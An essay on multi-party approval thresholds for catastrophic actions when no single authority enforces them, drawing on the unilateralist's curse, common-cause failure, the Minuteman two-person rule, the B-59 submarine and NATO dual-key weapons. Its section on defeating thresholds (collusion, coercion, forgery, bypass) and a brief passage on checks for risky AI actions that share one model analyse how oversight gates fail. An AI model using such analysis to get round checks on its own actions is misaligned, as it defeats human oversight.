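# Requiring several parties to approve catastrophic actions when no sovereign enforces the rule

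## What an approval threshold is, and what changes when no sovereign stands behind it

A threshold scheme is a rule that lets an action go ahead only if at least k of n named parties approve it. Banks use the simplest version, 2-of-2, for safe-deposit boxes that open only with two keys, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons that fire only if two people each give a correct command. The n parties are called approvers, or keyholders if they approve with a key. The party that wants to act is the requester. The gate is the device, supplier or procedure that blocks the action until enough approvers have approved it.

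In both examples a single authority, the bank or the government, controls access and sets the rules for it. It is much less clear that a threshold scheme could govern the synthesis of a dangerous pathogen or the large-scale deployment of AI agents. Laboratories, companies and states in many countries may be able to do these things, and no single authority has power over all of them.

### The danger of a single decision

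Requiring more than one approver matters because a single malicious or reckless person may be able to start a catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Few people would want to destroy a city, but in a large population some would, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happens. Bostrom thought it plausible that there would be hundreds. If a biological agent could kill billions from one release, a single group would be enough. He judged that if five semi-skilled people could produce such an agent in a year, civilization would probably last no more than a few years. These are thought experiments, and Bostrom left open whether any technology so destructive and so easy to use will ever exist.

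Well-meaning people can produce the same result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the others' caution fails to keep it secret.

The unilateralist's curse is the general form of this problem. Suppose that N people can each take some action alone, that each wants to take it only if it would do good overall, and that each judges its value with some random error. If p is the chance that one of them mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

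1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 people each have a 1% chance of wrongly acting, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance can also be high in small groups. In one of the paper's examples, the errors follow a bell curve and the action is bad by one standard deviation. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly acting, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about one half.

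The unilateralist's curse arises because the most optimistic estimate in the group determines whether the group acts. When anyone can act alone, the group is in effect using a 1-of-n threshold scheme. In an n-of-n scheme, everyone must agree, so the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, citing the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A majority vote falls between these extremes. It follows the median estimate, so one person's wild misjudgement has little effect, and in the paper's five-person model it does nearly as well as a decision-maker who knows the action's true value.

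One objection to approval thresholds is that they could block lone actors who do good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with such mavericks, but reply in part that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against them. The objection seems good for a leak or a scientific heresy. It has less force for an action that could kill millions, because one failure could outweigh many successes, which is a reason to keep threshold schemes for a short list of actions.

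### What a threshold achieves when errors are independent

The classic statement of the case for two keys comes from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial of 1975. Once different people or organisations hold the keys, one accident, one successful lie or one disloyal employee no longer suffices to open the lock. How much safer this makes the lock depends on k, on n and on how often each approver errs. Adams, in *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a NASA note on reliability, gives the formula for the chance of k or more successes in n independent trials:

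P = the sum, from i = k to i = n, of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

The fraction in square brackets is the number of ways to choose i parties out of n, and the rest is the chance that exactly those parties succeed. The user of the formula decides what counts as a "success". For a dangerous request, it should be a wrongful approval.

Suppose each approver wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, independently of the others. Under a 2-of-2 rule, a bad request passes only if both err, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Under 3-of-5, at least three must err. There are ten ways to pick three approvers from five, so the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Four or five errors add another 0.003%, for a total of about 0.12%, roughly one-fortieth of the rate for a single approver.

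The scheme must also let proper requests through, but approvers fall ill, lose keys and miss messages. Suppose each approver is independently unavailable 10% of the time and approves every proper request when available. A 2-of-2 scheme works only when both approvers are available, which is 81% of the time, so it blocks 19% of proper requests. A 3-of-5 scheme fails only when at least three of the five are unavailable at once, so it blocks about 0.9%.

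When n is fixed, raising k reduces wrongful release but increases wrongful blocking. With five approvers, requiring only one approval would let through 23% of bad requests and block almost no proper ones, while requiring all five would let through practically no bad requests but block 41% of proper ones. Adding approvers eases this tradeoff, which is why 3-of-5 makes fewer errors of both kinds than 2-of-2. The choice of k then depends on which error does more harm. Catastrophic actions call for a high k, but delays also do harm, as when a vaccine laboratory waits weeks for a missing signature, and a gate that often blocks proper work gives everyone a motive to find a way around it.

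The 0.12% chance of a wrongful release under 3-of-5 applies to a single request. If a requester can ask again after each refusal, and the approvers judge afresh each time, the chance rises to about 11% over a hundred attempts. It would be lower if the approvers remembered earlier refusals.

### Errors that approvers share

All of these numbers depend on the parties being independent. Adams says the formula leaves out common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or corrupts several parties at once. In one of his exercises, a military planner has eight helicopters, each 80% reliable, and needs six of them for a rescue. The formula gives a 79.7% chance of success, but Adams notes that this calculation ignores common causes, such as a sandstorm that would ground all eight.

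Like the sandstorm, a single fault can affect several approvers at once. They may use the same software, read the same false briefing or be paid by the same employer. Suppose that such a fault makes every approver say yes to 1% of bad requests, and that they err independently on the other 99%, as before. A 3-of-5 scheme then lets through 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1% of bad requests, nearly ten times the earlier 0.12%.

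| Rule | Bad requests released, independent errors | Bad requests released, with 1% common-cause failure | Proper requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 19% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 0.09% |

Going from five approvers to nine cuts the independent errors by a factor of 35 but barely changes the total, and adding more approvers can't bring it below 1%. Engineers see the same pattern in machinery. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA conference paper, reports that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that where they matter, using more than two or three identical units usually gains little. A tenth of a 5% error rate would be 0.5%, so the table's 1% is somewhat pessimistic by comparison. But Jones's figure is for equipment, and people who work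 in one building under one manager may well share more of their mistakes than machines do.

The remedy is to make the approvers different from one another. For hardware, Jones recommends different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared control, power or location. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that requiring many checks before authorizing a risky AI action gives little assurance if the checks share a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption. Five AI systems built on one model might be close to a single approver. Two people with different employers and different sources of information may therefore provide more assurance than five colleagues. However, approvers from rival states or companies may refuse proper requests for reasons unrelated to safety.

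### The work a sovereign does

In a threshold scheme, a sovereign is a single authority that can appoint the approvers, force every requester to get their approval, and punish anyone who acts without it. Writers on computer security could assume that such an authority existed. Saltzer and Schroeder, for example, define an unauthorized act as one contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information. The world as a whole has no such authority. Bostrom calls its present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which there is no reliable way to solve global problems that involve vital national security interests. Even within their own borders, states enforce rules imperfectly, because they cannot watch closely enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking them.

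Without an appointing authority, people will dispute who the approvers should be. Bostrom and colleagues point out two problems with the obvious choice, which is to give a vote to everyone able to take the action. Two out of three capable parties might favour an action that almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose. More subtly, the vote would be biased towards enthusiasts, since parties that chose not to develop the technology because they thought it a bad idea would have no vote.

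Making everyone seek approval before acting is probably the sovereign's hardest job to replace. National laws do this within borders, but Bostrom and colleagues observe that if everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between nations, because the country with the most optimistic view of an action is the most likely to allow it. If twenty countries each ran a 3-of-5 scheme with independent errors, and a requester could apply in all of them, the chance of at least one wrongful release would rise from 0.12% for a single country to about 2.3%. If one of the twenty had no scheme, the requester could act there and avoid the other nineteen. Bostrom and colleagues also describe five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project with worldwide consequences. Four agree to hold a vote and abide by it. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever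 the result. The four can exclude it from the vote, but that wouldn't stop the project.

Punishment works only if someone can detect the violation and the violator has something left to lose. Saltzer and Schroeder compare systems that record a breach instead of preventing it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. The thief gets the papers, but the owner sees the damage and can change the plans they described. A record of who released a pathogen would come too late for a similar remedy. The threat of punishment might still deter a company or a government, but it would not deter the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

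Without a sovereign, other mechanisms may partly enforce an approval threshold. Cryptographers can split a key so that any k pieces are enough to rebuild it, which enforces the threshold without police, but only for whatever the key opens. When a market has few suppliers, they can control access to what an action requires. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a small number of closely monitored firms could make DNA to order so that customers need not own the machines. A treaty partner may be able to punish a violator by leaving the treaty. The questions to ask about each case, from missile crews to AI delegates, are therefore who picks the approvers, what makes the action depend on their approval, and what happens to those who act without it.

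### Four ways to defeat a threshold

The error rates above apply to honest approvers who make mistakes. An adversary can attack the scheme in other ways, so each case also needs to be checked for whether any of them defeated it.

Collusion is an agreement among approvers, or between approvers and the requester, to approve requests that each approver was meant to check. It reduces the number of independent judgements without changing the number of approvers. If three of five approvers always vote as one of them decides, that approver can get any request through a 3-of-5 scheme.

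Coercion means obtaining an approval by threat or force. A higher k makes this harder because the attacker must reach more people, but the same attacker may prefer to block approvals instead. An attacker can stop a k-of-n scheme from approving anything by silencing n − k + 1 approvers, which means three people under 3-of-5 and only one under 2-of-2.

An approval is forged if the approver never gave it, or if she approved something other than what the requester then carried out. In the second case, every signature can be genuine. Saltzer and Schroeder require a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which deals with impostors. An approver also needs to know what she is approving, and Sienicki and Sienicki add that she needs a practical ability to refuse. Sending all the approvers the same false description deliberately creates a common-cause failure.

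Bypass means carrying out the action by a route that doesn't pass through the gate, so changing k or n does not prevent it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the opposite complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. An engineer can aim for that inside one computer, but across many countries a realistic aim is to make the other routes expensive. Saltzer and Schroeder's test is to compare the cost of getting around a mechanism with the likely attacker's resources. A state may easily afford to get around a gate that would stop a lone student.

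## The two-person rule and launch votes in United States missile crews

The United States Air Force requires the approval of several officers before it can fire a Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that sits in an underground silo and can reach another continent in about half an hour. A threshold scheme has nearly every advantage here because a sovereign government appoints the approvers, builds the system that checks for their approval, and punishes people who break the rules.

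The scheme is based on the two-person rule, which the Air Force calls the Two-Person Concept. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes it as requiring at least two people to be present at many stages of work with nuclear weapons, so that nobody can carry out an unauthorized procedure alone. It covers far more than launches. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) require two people to install every tamper seal and forbid any individual to handle a combination of codes that would reveal how to launch a weapon.

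### From the order to the launch

Five launch control centres serve a squadron of 50 missiles. Each is a buried capsule staffed by two officers, a commander and a deputy, who have primary responsibility for ten missiles and backup responsibility for the other 40.

A launch order starts with the president, who must prove his identity. An officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters, and the president must read the matching response from a laminated card, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs. The command centre then transmits the order to the crews.

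The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a crew would have checked a launch order at Delta One, a Cold War launch centre that is now a museum. An alarm sounds, and a coded message comes over a speaker. Both officers decode it and compare it with authenticators, codes that stay sealed in the capsule until a crew needs them. A false order from someone who didn't know these codes would fail the check. According to Cannon's *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2018), the launch keys are in a small container with two locks that opens only with both officers' combinations.

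The crew then enables the missiles using an unlock code that arrives with the order. In Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, an officer compares this step to cocking a pistol. To send the missiles one launch vote, the officers must turn a key and three other switches at the same moment. At Delta One the two key switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. A second vote must come from another centre or from an airborne command post, an aircraft equipped to launch the missiles by radio.

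Bruce Blair was a launch officer in the 1970s and later became a prominent critic of how the United States controls its nuclear weapons. In an interview for the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*, he recalled that his crew could fire within 60 seconds of receiving an order.

A launch from the ground therefore takes at least four officers in two places, which also makes coercion difficult. Each officer carried a sidearm, but an officer who shot his partner could not turn both keys at once. A gunman who forced one crew to vote would also need a second crew's vote.

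### Blocking a launch

A crew can also stop a launch. The commander's panel has an inhibit switch, and Cannon notes that crews normally left its plastic cover open so they could reach it instantly. The 1996 rules require a crew to inhibit at once if its equipment shows a launch command but the crew has no authenticated order. At least two centres must be able to watch and inhibit every operational missile. If only one can, its crew must normally remove the launch codes from that centre, or technicians must lock the missiles in a safe state. If an emergency requires returning launch codes to that last centre, a second crew joins the first underground, and both crews must authenticate the order.

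Officers quoted by Wiese say that one crew cannot launch by itself, but the 1996 rules suggest a slightly weaker safeguard. They set a timer on any lone vote so that other crews have time to notice the vote and inhibit it. The timer runs for at least 30 minutes in one version of the Minuteman system and six hours in another. It would serve little purpose unless a lone vote could eventually take effect, presumably so that one surviving centre could still retaliate after an attack. An immediate launch would then require two votes, while a delayed launch would require only one, provided no other crew inhibited it.

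The inhibit switch creates the opposite danger, because one crew could use it to block a valid order. Several centres acting together can therefore override a centre that blocks one. The Air Force calls its ability to launch when ordered "positive control" and its ability to prevent any other launch "nuclear surety". Positive control guards against blocking proper requests and nuclear surety guards against releasing bad ones, which are the two errors possible in any threshold scheme.

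The system strongly favours carrying out valid orders. Suppose one officer in 20 would refuse to turn a key. Both members of a crew would then comply about 90% of the time (0.95²), and by the binomial formula, the chance that at least two of the five crews would vote to launch is 99.96%. Even if half of all officers refused, the squadron would still launch 37% of the time. These figures assume that officers decide independently, and they leave out inhibit commands and the airborne command post. The aircraft makes blocking a launch harder because it can launch the missiles even if every crew on the ground has been compromised. Since it could also bypass honest crews, the rules require crews to deny the aircraft access until they receive authority to grant it.

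### One person decides

All these checks test only whether the president gave the order, not whether the order is sane or lawful. Vice President Dick Cheney said on Fox News that the president "doesn't have to check with anybody", as quoted in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). The many approvers below the president form a k-of-n scheme for carrying out the order, but the decision to launch is 1-of-1 because the president makes it alone.

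The president's authority comes from law and military obedience more than from technology. Blair pointed out that the military holds the codes to unlock the missiles and authorize their firing, and that the codes on the president's card are neither necessary nor sufficient to start a nuclear war. The president has also not always been the only person with authority. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), the historian Alex Wellerstein says that Eisenhower allowed the military to use some weapons without his permission in very bad circumstances.

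The Air Force also selects its approvers partly for their willingness to obey. Its Personnel Reliability Program monitors whether people with access to nuclear weapons are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. Wiese reports that the program removes people who are more likely to launch without an order and people who are less likely to turn their keys when they get one. This screening makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it also makes officers' responses to a presidential order more alike. A reckless but authentic order would be a common-cause failure, because it would reach every crew at once and each crew would have been trained and screened to carry it out.

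Major Harold Hering, who had been a rescue pilot in the Vietnam War, raised this problem in 1973 while training as a launch officer in California. When instructors discussed pre-emptive strikes, he asked what safeguards existed if the president made a crazy decision. He later told Radiolab that he was very satisfied with the checks on crews but found a "complete void" at the level where an order began. Asked to put his question in writing, Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but that he would have to place blind faith in one man's judgement, including his health and personality. The Air Force pulled him out of training about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know. A board of inquiry rejected his appeal, and he eventually left the service and became a truck driver.

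Defense Secretary James Schlesinger seems to have shared that concern. During the Watergate scandal, he was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual orders. If the reports are accurate, Schlesinger tried to make himself a second approver, although no law gave him that role.

### A second approver at the top

Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause, and to keep presidents from deciding hastily to retaliate. One direct way to do this would be to require a second official, such as the secretary of defense, to agree, making the decision a 2-of-2 scheme.

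The usual objection to requiring a second approver is that there isn't time. The Japan Times (2017) describes a scenario in which 100 Russian missiles are due to hit the United States in 30 minutes or less. Blair estimated that the president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire America's land-based missiles. Finding and briefing a second approver could use up much of that time. If the approver were unreachable 10% of the time, the rule could block one proper order in ten. Allowing any one of three officials to approve would cut this to one in a thousand if their absences were independent, but an attack on Washington might make all three unreachable.

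A second objection is that an enemy who thought the second approver might refuse could be more tempted to attack. Slate reports that officials have made a similar argument against encouraging crews to debate their orders, saying that doubts about whether crews would fire could weaken the deterrent.

Speed matters much less for a first strike, the case that troubled Hering, because the president chooses when to begin it. Deterrence still matters, since a threat to use nuclear weapons first in defence of an ally would be less credible if two people had to agree. But a country could reasonably accept that loss of credibility to prevent one person from starting a nuclear war.

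Even for retaliation, the president's short deadline is partly a policy choice, because the United States keeps its land-based missiles ready to launch before incoming warheads can destroy them. The adviser William Odom recommended dropping the option to launch before impact from the war plan (National Security Archive, 2019), but the government disregarded him. George W. Bush later said, as a presidential candidate, that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch.

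### Sleeping officers and the zeros dispute

The two-person rule depends on the habits of tired crews working 24-hour shifts underground. The 1996 rules let one officer sleep while the other keeps watch, but both must be awake in certain situations, such as when the centre's blast door is open or the authenticators are unlocked. In 2013, crews at Minot in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana deliberately left the blast door open while one officer slept. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force gave administrative punishments to both members of each crew. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who led Air Force Global Strike Command, blamed poor discipline rather than a lack of training. According to the report, the missiles' security was not compromised.

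In a separate case at Minot, three crew members fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. The Air Force barred them from missile work, reprimanded them and docked their pay for two months, Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported. POGO, an American watchdog group, described a case closer to collusion, in which two officers signed a statement that they had destroyed launch devices, then took the devices home. Requiring two signatures gave no protection because both signers were taking part in the deception.

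A longer dispute concerns the code that unlocked the missiles. In the early 1960s, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara believed that he had put locks on the Minuteman force to prevent an unauthorized launch. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the locks to eight zeros so that they could not delay a launch in wartime. He recalled that his own checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other number. McNamara was outraged when Blair told him about the zeros decades later.

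The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied with a page from a 1973 technical manual that gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches. The zeros could have been a resting position that crews changed before a launch, but the launch checklist in the same manual had no step for entering a code. The crew only had to turn a switch. A revised checklist from 1978 included a step for inserting an unlock code.

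Blair's best evidence may be Strategic Air Command's own history of 1977. It describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and install panels that worked only with a code sent in the launch order. The programme would have been unnecessary if crews had already depended on a code from outside. In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) objected that Blair had confused permissive action links, a type of electronic lock for nuclear weapons, with other "use control systems". That may affect what to call the Minuteman lock, but it doesn't refute the evidence that crews could open it on their own. The evidence favours Blair on the main point, even if the Air Force had some technical reason to deny that the zeros were a "code".

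Before 1977, the launch machinery could verify that enough officers had turned their keys, but not that anyone had ordered them to. Enough colluding crews could have launched missiles without an order from the president. After the change that year, crews also needed a code that they did not have.

### Whether extra guards can lower security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, lists three ways this could happen in Sagan's account: common-mode error (also called common-cause failure); social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work; and overcompensation, in which added protection leads people to take more risks.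 Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that extra guards can backfire under the model's assumptions, but not how often they do in practice.

Hiring a traitor is one common-mode error. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and any corrupt guard can let attackers in, the chance that a site has at least one corrupt guard is 9.6% with ten guards and 18% with twenty. Launch votes largely avoid this problem because one corrupt officer cannot launch a missile. Access to the capsule is more vulnerable because each person who can let an intruder in adds some risk.

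A single equipment fault can also affect many missiles at once. Cronk (2010) reported in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* that a fault at a base in Wyoming in October 2010 cut communication between a control centre and 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes. A former launch officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer* blamed a single circuit board, although one officer told Wiese that the weapon system had no single points of failure. The Air Force said that the public was never in danger, and a loss of contact is very different from an unauthorized launch. But crews cannot inhibit missiles they cannot communicate with, so a wider fault of this kind could disable several of their safeguards at once.

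Some evidence suggests that crews shirked. Visitors to a launch centre had to pass a fence, an identity check and an electrically locked door before they reached the blast doors. Officers who left the last door open may have relied on the people guarding the earlier barriers, although the report of the 2013 cases does not establish their motive. Blair wrote that crews had slept on duty against the rules for years before 1977, and that the Air Force had knowingly tolerated it.

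Overcompensation is harder to find. Strategic Air Command decided to weaken the two-person rule before it decided to add the unlock codes of 1977, so the weaker rule was not a response to them. It wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts and more tired officers. It therefore decided to let one officer sleep, then added the codes to make up for the lost vigilance. Security probably improved overall, because crews had been sleeping anyway and could no longer launch without a code from outside. Sagan's warning applies more to the people guarding the missiles than to the launch votes.

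### The Soviet submarine B-59

Unlike Hering, one officer in the Cuban Missile Crisis seems to have influenced an actual launch decision. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On October 27, American ships and aircraft forced one of them, B-59, to the surface. In a popular version of the story, told in The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, both wanted to fire the torpedo. Their approval would normally have been enough. But Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard, and his right to a say in effect changed a 2-of-2 rule to 3-of-3. He refused, and the submarine did not fire.

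The evidence for such a rule is weak. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes the vote as a private pact among the three men, who had promised to decide for themselves if they could not reach Moscow. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit, gave a different account in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). He recalled that Savitsky, the captain, shouted that they would blast the Americans, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and made the decision to surface himself.

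Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced (National Security Archive, 2022). In his version, searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft convinced Savitsky that war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down before the order reached the torpedo officer.

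Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but his only known public account, a 1997 speech translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, mentions neither a vote nor any intervention by him. He said the lights had blinded the captain, who could give no orders until he could see again and saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov may have wanted to protect the navy's reputation, since he began the speech by attacking a newspaper story about the nuclear torpedo, so his omission doesn't disprove the others' accounts.

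Savitsky probably came close to ordering a nuclear attack, and Arkhipov probably helped stop him. No direct witness supports the claim that Arkhipov held a formal veto. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov noticed something the captain had missed, had enough standing to make him listen, and had time to do so because a stairway was blocked.

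## Dual-key nuclear weapons shared by two states

The officers in a Minuteman capsule all served one government, as did those aboard B-59. From the late 1950s, the United States put "dual-key" nuclear missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, which were supposed to fire only if both the United States and the host country agreed. The host country supplied the missile's crew, the United States kept the warhead, and each had to act before a launch. This was a 2-of-2 scheme between governments with no common sovereign. All four countries belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, but NATO could not make a member approve a launch or punish one that launched alone.

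### Two keys and a promise to consult

In July 1956 American officials informally asked Britain about basing intermediate-range missiles there, but the Suez crisis interrupted the talks. According to Twigg and Scott (2000), the missile, called Thor, afterwards became a useful way to repair relations between the two countries, although Britain's Air Ministry was sceptical about it.

The Americans wanted their own servicemen to run the Thor missile sites, but the British government resisted because of political pressure at home. Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* says they compromised by having Royal Air Force crews operate the missiles while the warheads stayed under American control, as the American McMahon Act required. Sixty Thors began arriving in August 1958, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. Launching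 one required both a British key and an American key.

The Thor agreement of February 1958 backed the keys with a political promise that the two governments would decide jointly whether to use the missiles. In June, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and President Eisenhower concluded the Murphy–Dean Agreement, which set out how they would consult each other. *A matter of joint decision*, a history of that agreement, explains that it covered American nuclear forces based in Britain as well as British forces with American warheads, and that later leaders reaffirmed it. Under an existing understanding about American bases in Britain, the two governments would decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time". That wording leaves it largely unclear what would happen if they disagreed while Soviet missiles were on their way.

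Most other NATO countries refused to take such missiles. According to Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, only Italy and Turkey accepted them. Under an October 1959 agreement, Turkey would own fifteen Jupiter missiles and the United States would own their warheads.

At each Jupiter site, three missiles stood upright with their warheads attached, ready to launch within 15 minutes. A State Department official who toured allied bases in April 1962 described the controls in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). An American officer in the launch van wore three keys, one for each missile, and nobody was supposed to be able to fuel a missile or prepare it for firing until he unlocked it. A second person had the combination to a safe holding a firing key, which he was to take out only after receiving an authenticated order from NATO's military headquarters in Europe. His identity is blacked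 out in the declassified copy, but he was presumably an officer of the host country.

At first, American crews manned Turkey's missiles while Turkish crews trained. The Turkish air force took over the first three missiles on October 19, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Until then, Americans could presumably have carried out every step of a launch, and Turkey's share in the decision depended largely on the United States keeping its word.

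### One guard beside an armed aircraft

Members of the United States Congress inspected these arrangements in late 1960, touring more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) reported on the tour in a letter to President Kennedy the following February. The law required the United States to keep custody of its weapons until hostilities began, but the committee had long argued that the country was sharing possession with its allies. Representative Chet Holifield, who led the tour, called the American custody system "fictional" and warned of accidental detonations and unauthorized use. The committee's study also opposed building the Jupiter sites in Turkey, which it considered vulnerable and politically unstable, and suggested giving NATO submarine-launched missiles instead.

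In the best-known story from the tour, the visitors reportedly found a German or Turkish plane on a runway, armed with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with an allied pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked what he would do if the pilot decided to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead. The details are hazy, including which country this happened in.

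The State Department official's account of a German base in 1962 is firmer evidence of much the same situation. One American custodian with a pistol stood by each armed aircraft, and a German guard with a machine pistol stood almost beside him. The American was to fire only to defend his own life or if the German air force asked him to. A painted circle around the plane marked an area that nobody could enter alone. The U.S. Air Force had originally planned for two Americans to watch each other there, as under the two-person rule, but the German guard watched the American instead. He may have been a reasonable check on a disturbed custodian, but the arrangement did nothing to stop German commanders from deciding to use the bomb.

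At the Jupiter sites, the official called American custody "essentially symbolic". Host-country personnel controlled the gate, and the American patrolling inside could not watch both the warheads and the launch van. With the American officer in the van out of the way, a determined intruder could eventually have reached the electrical connections and launched a missile without the officer's key. Yet the previous August, government lawyers had defended the system partly by arguing that Americans controlled access to the weapons. Security was better at the Army's storage sites, where the weapons were further from being usable because the warheads were kept apart from their missiles and guns. Americans did control access there and could use force to protect the warheads.

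The official reported no attempt by an ally to seize a weapon. He thought the Jupiter sites were well protected against everyone except a host government acting on a deliberate plan, or local forces in a revolt. Even then, the crews probably could not have aimed the missiles at new targets, because a special staff at NATO headquarters did the calculations. Aircraft lacked this safeguard. He thought the main risk was that an allied force would use the weapons too early in a crisis with the Soviet Union. This could happen when its government and the American government disagreed about what to do, which is when a second approver's refusal is supposed to count.

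If the host can seize the weapon and fire it alone, it can bypass an American refusal, and the 2-of-2 scheme becomes 1-of-1. A second key therefore adds little protection unless the weapon cannot work without it.

### A lock inside the weapon

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, which is designed not to detonate until someone enters the right number. The code can be kept at a distant headquarters, which sends it with the order to fire. An ally that overpowers the guard and takes the weapon still lacks the code that headquarters would send to approve its use.

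The committee had asked Agnew and another consultant, John Foster, to look into such locks in 1960, according to a committee statement published by the National Security Archive. After reading the committee's report, Kennedy halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies and had officials study how to control them. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes a presidential memorandum of April 6, 1961 on protecting the weapons in Europe against unauthorized use. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the weapons were already safe enough and considered readiness more important. Engineers had called the device a "prescribed action link" but changed "prescribed" to "permissive", apparently hoping the military would find it less objectionable.

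Kennedy ordered the locks on June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The order covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him cheaper options, the smallest of which covered only the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert. Equipping all the weapons would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

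Wiesner listed four things that a lock might do, in order of increasing difficulty. It could stop a single psychotic person, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force. He expected the available locks to deter troops who already held the weapons from using them without permission. He did not think the locks could fully protect against seizure, because someone with enough time might work around them. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tampered with it.

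Some later locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, and the most advanced were also designed to disable it if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Limiting attempts matters a great deal when codes are short. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so someone trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. If the weapon disabled itself after five wrong guesses, the chance of finding the code would be 0.05%. With six digits, it would be 0.0005%. Proposals for AI chips also include hardware designed to stop its owner from bypassing its controls.

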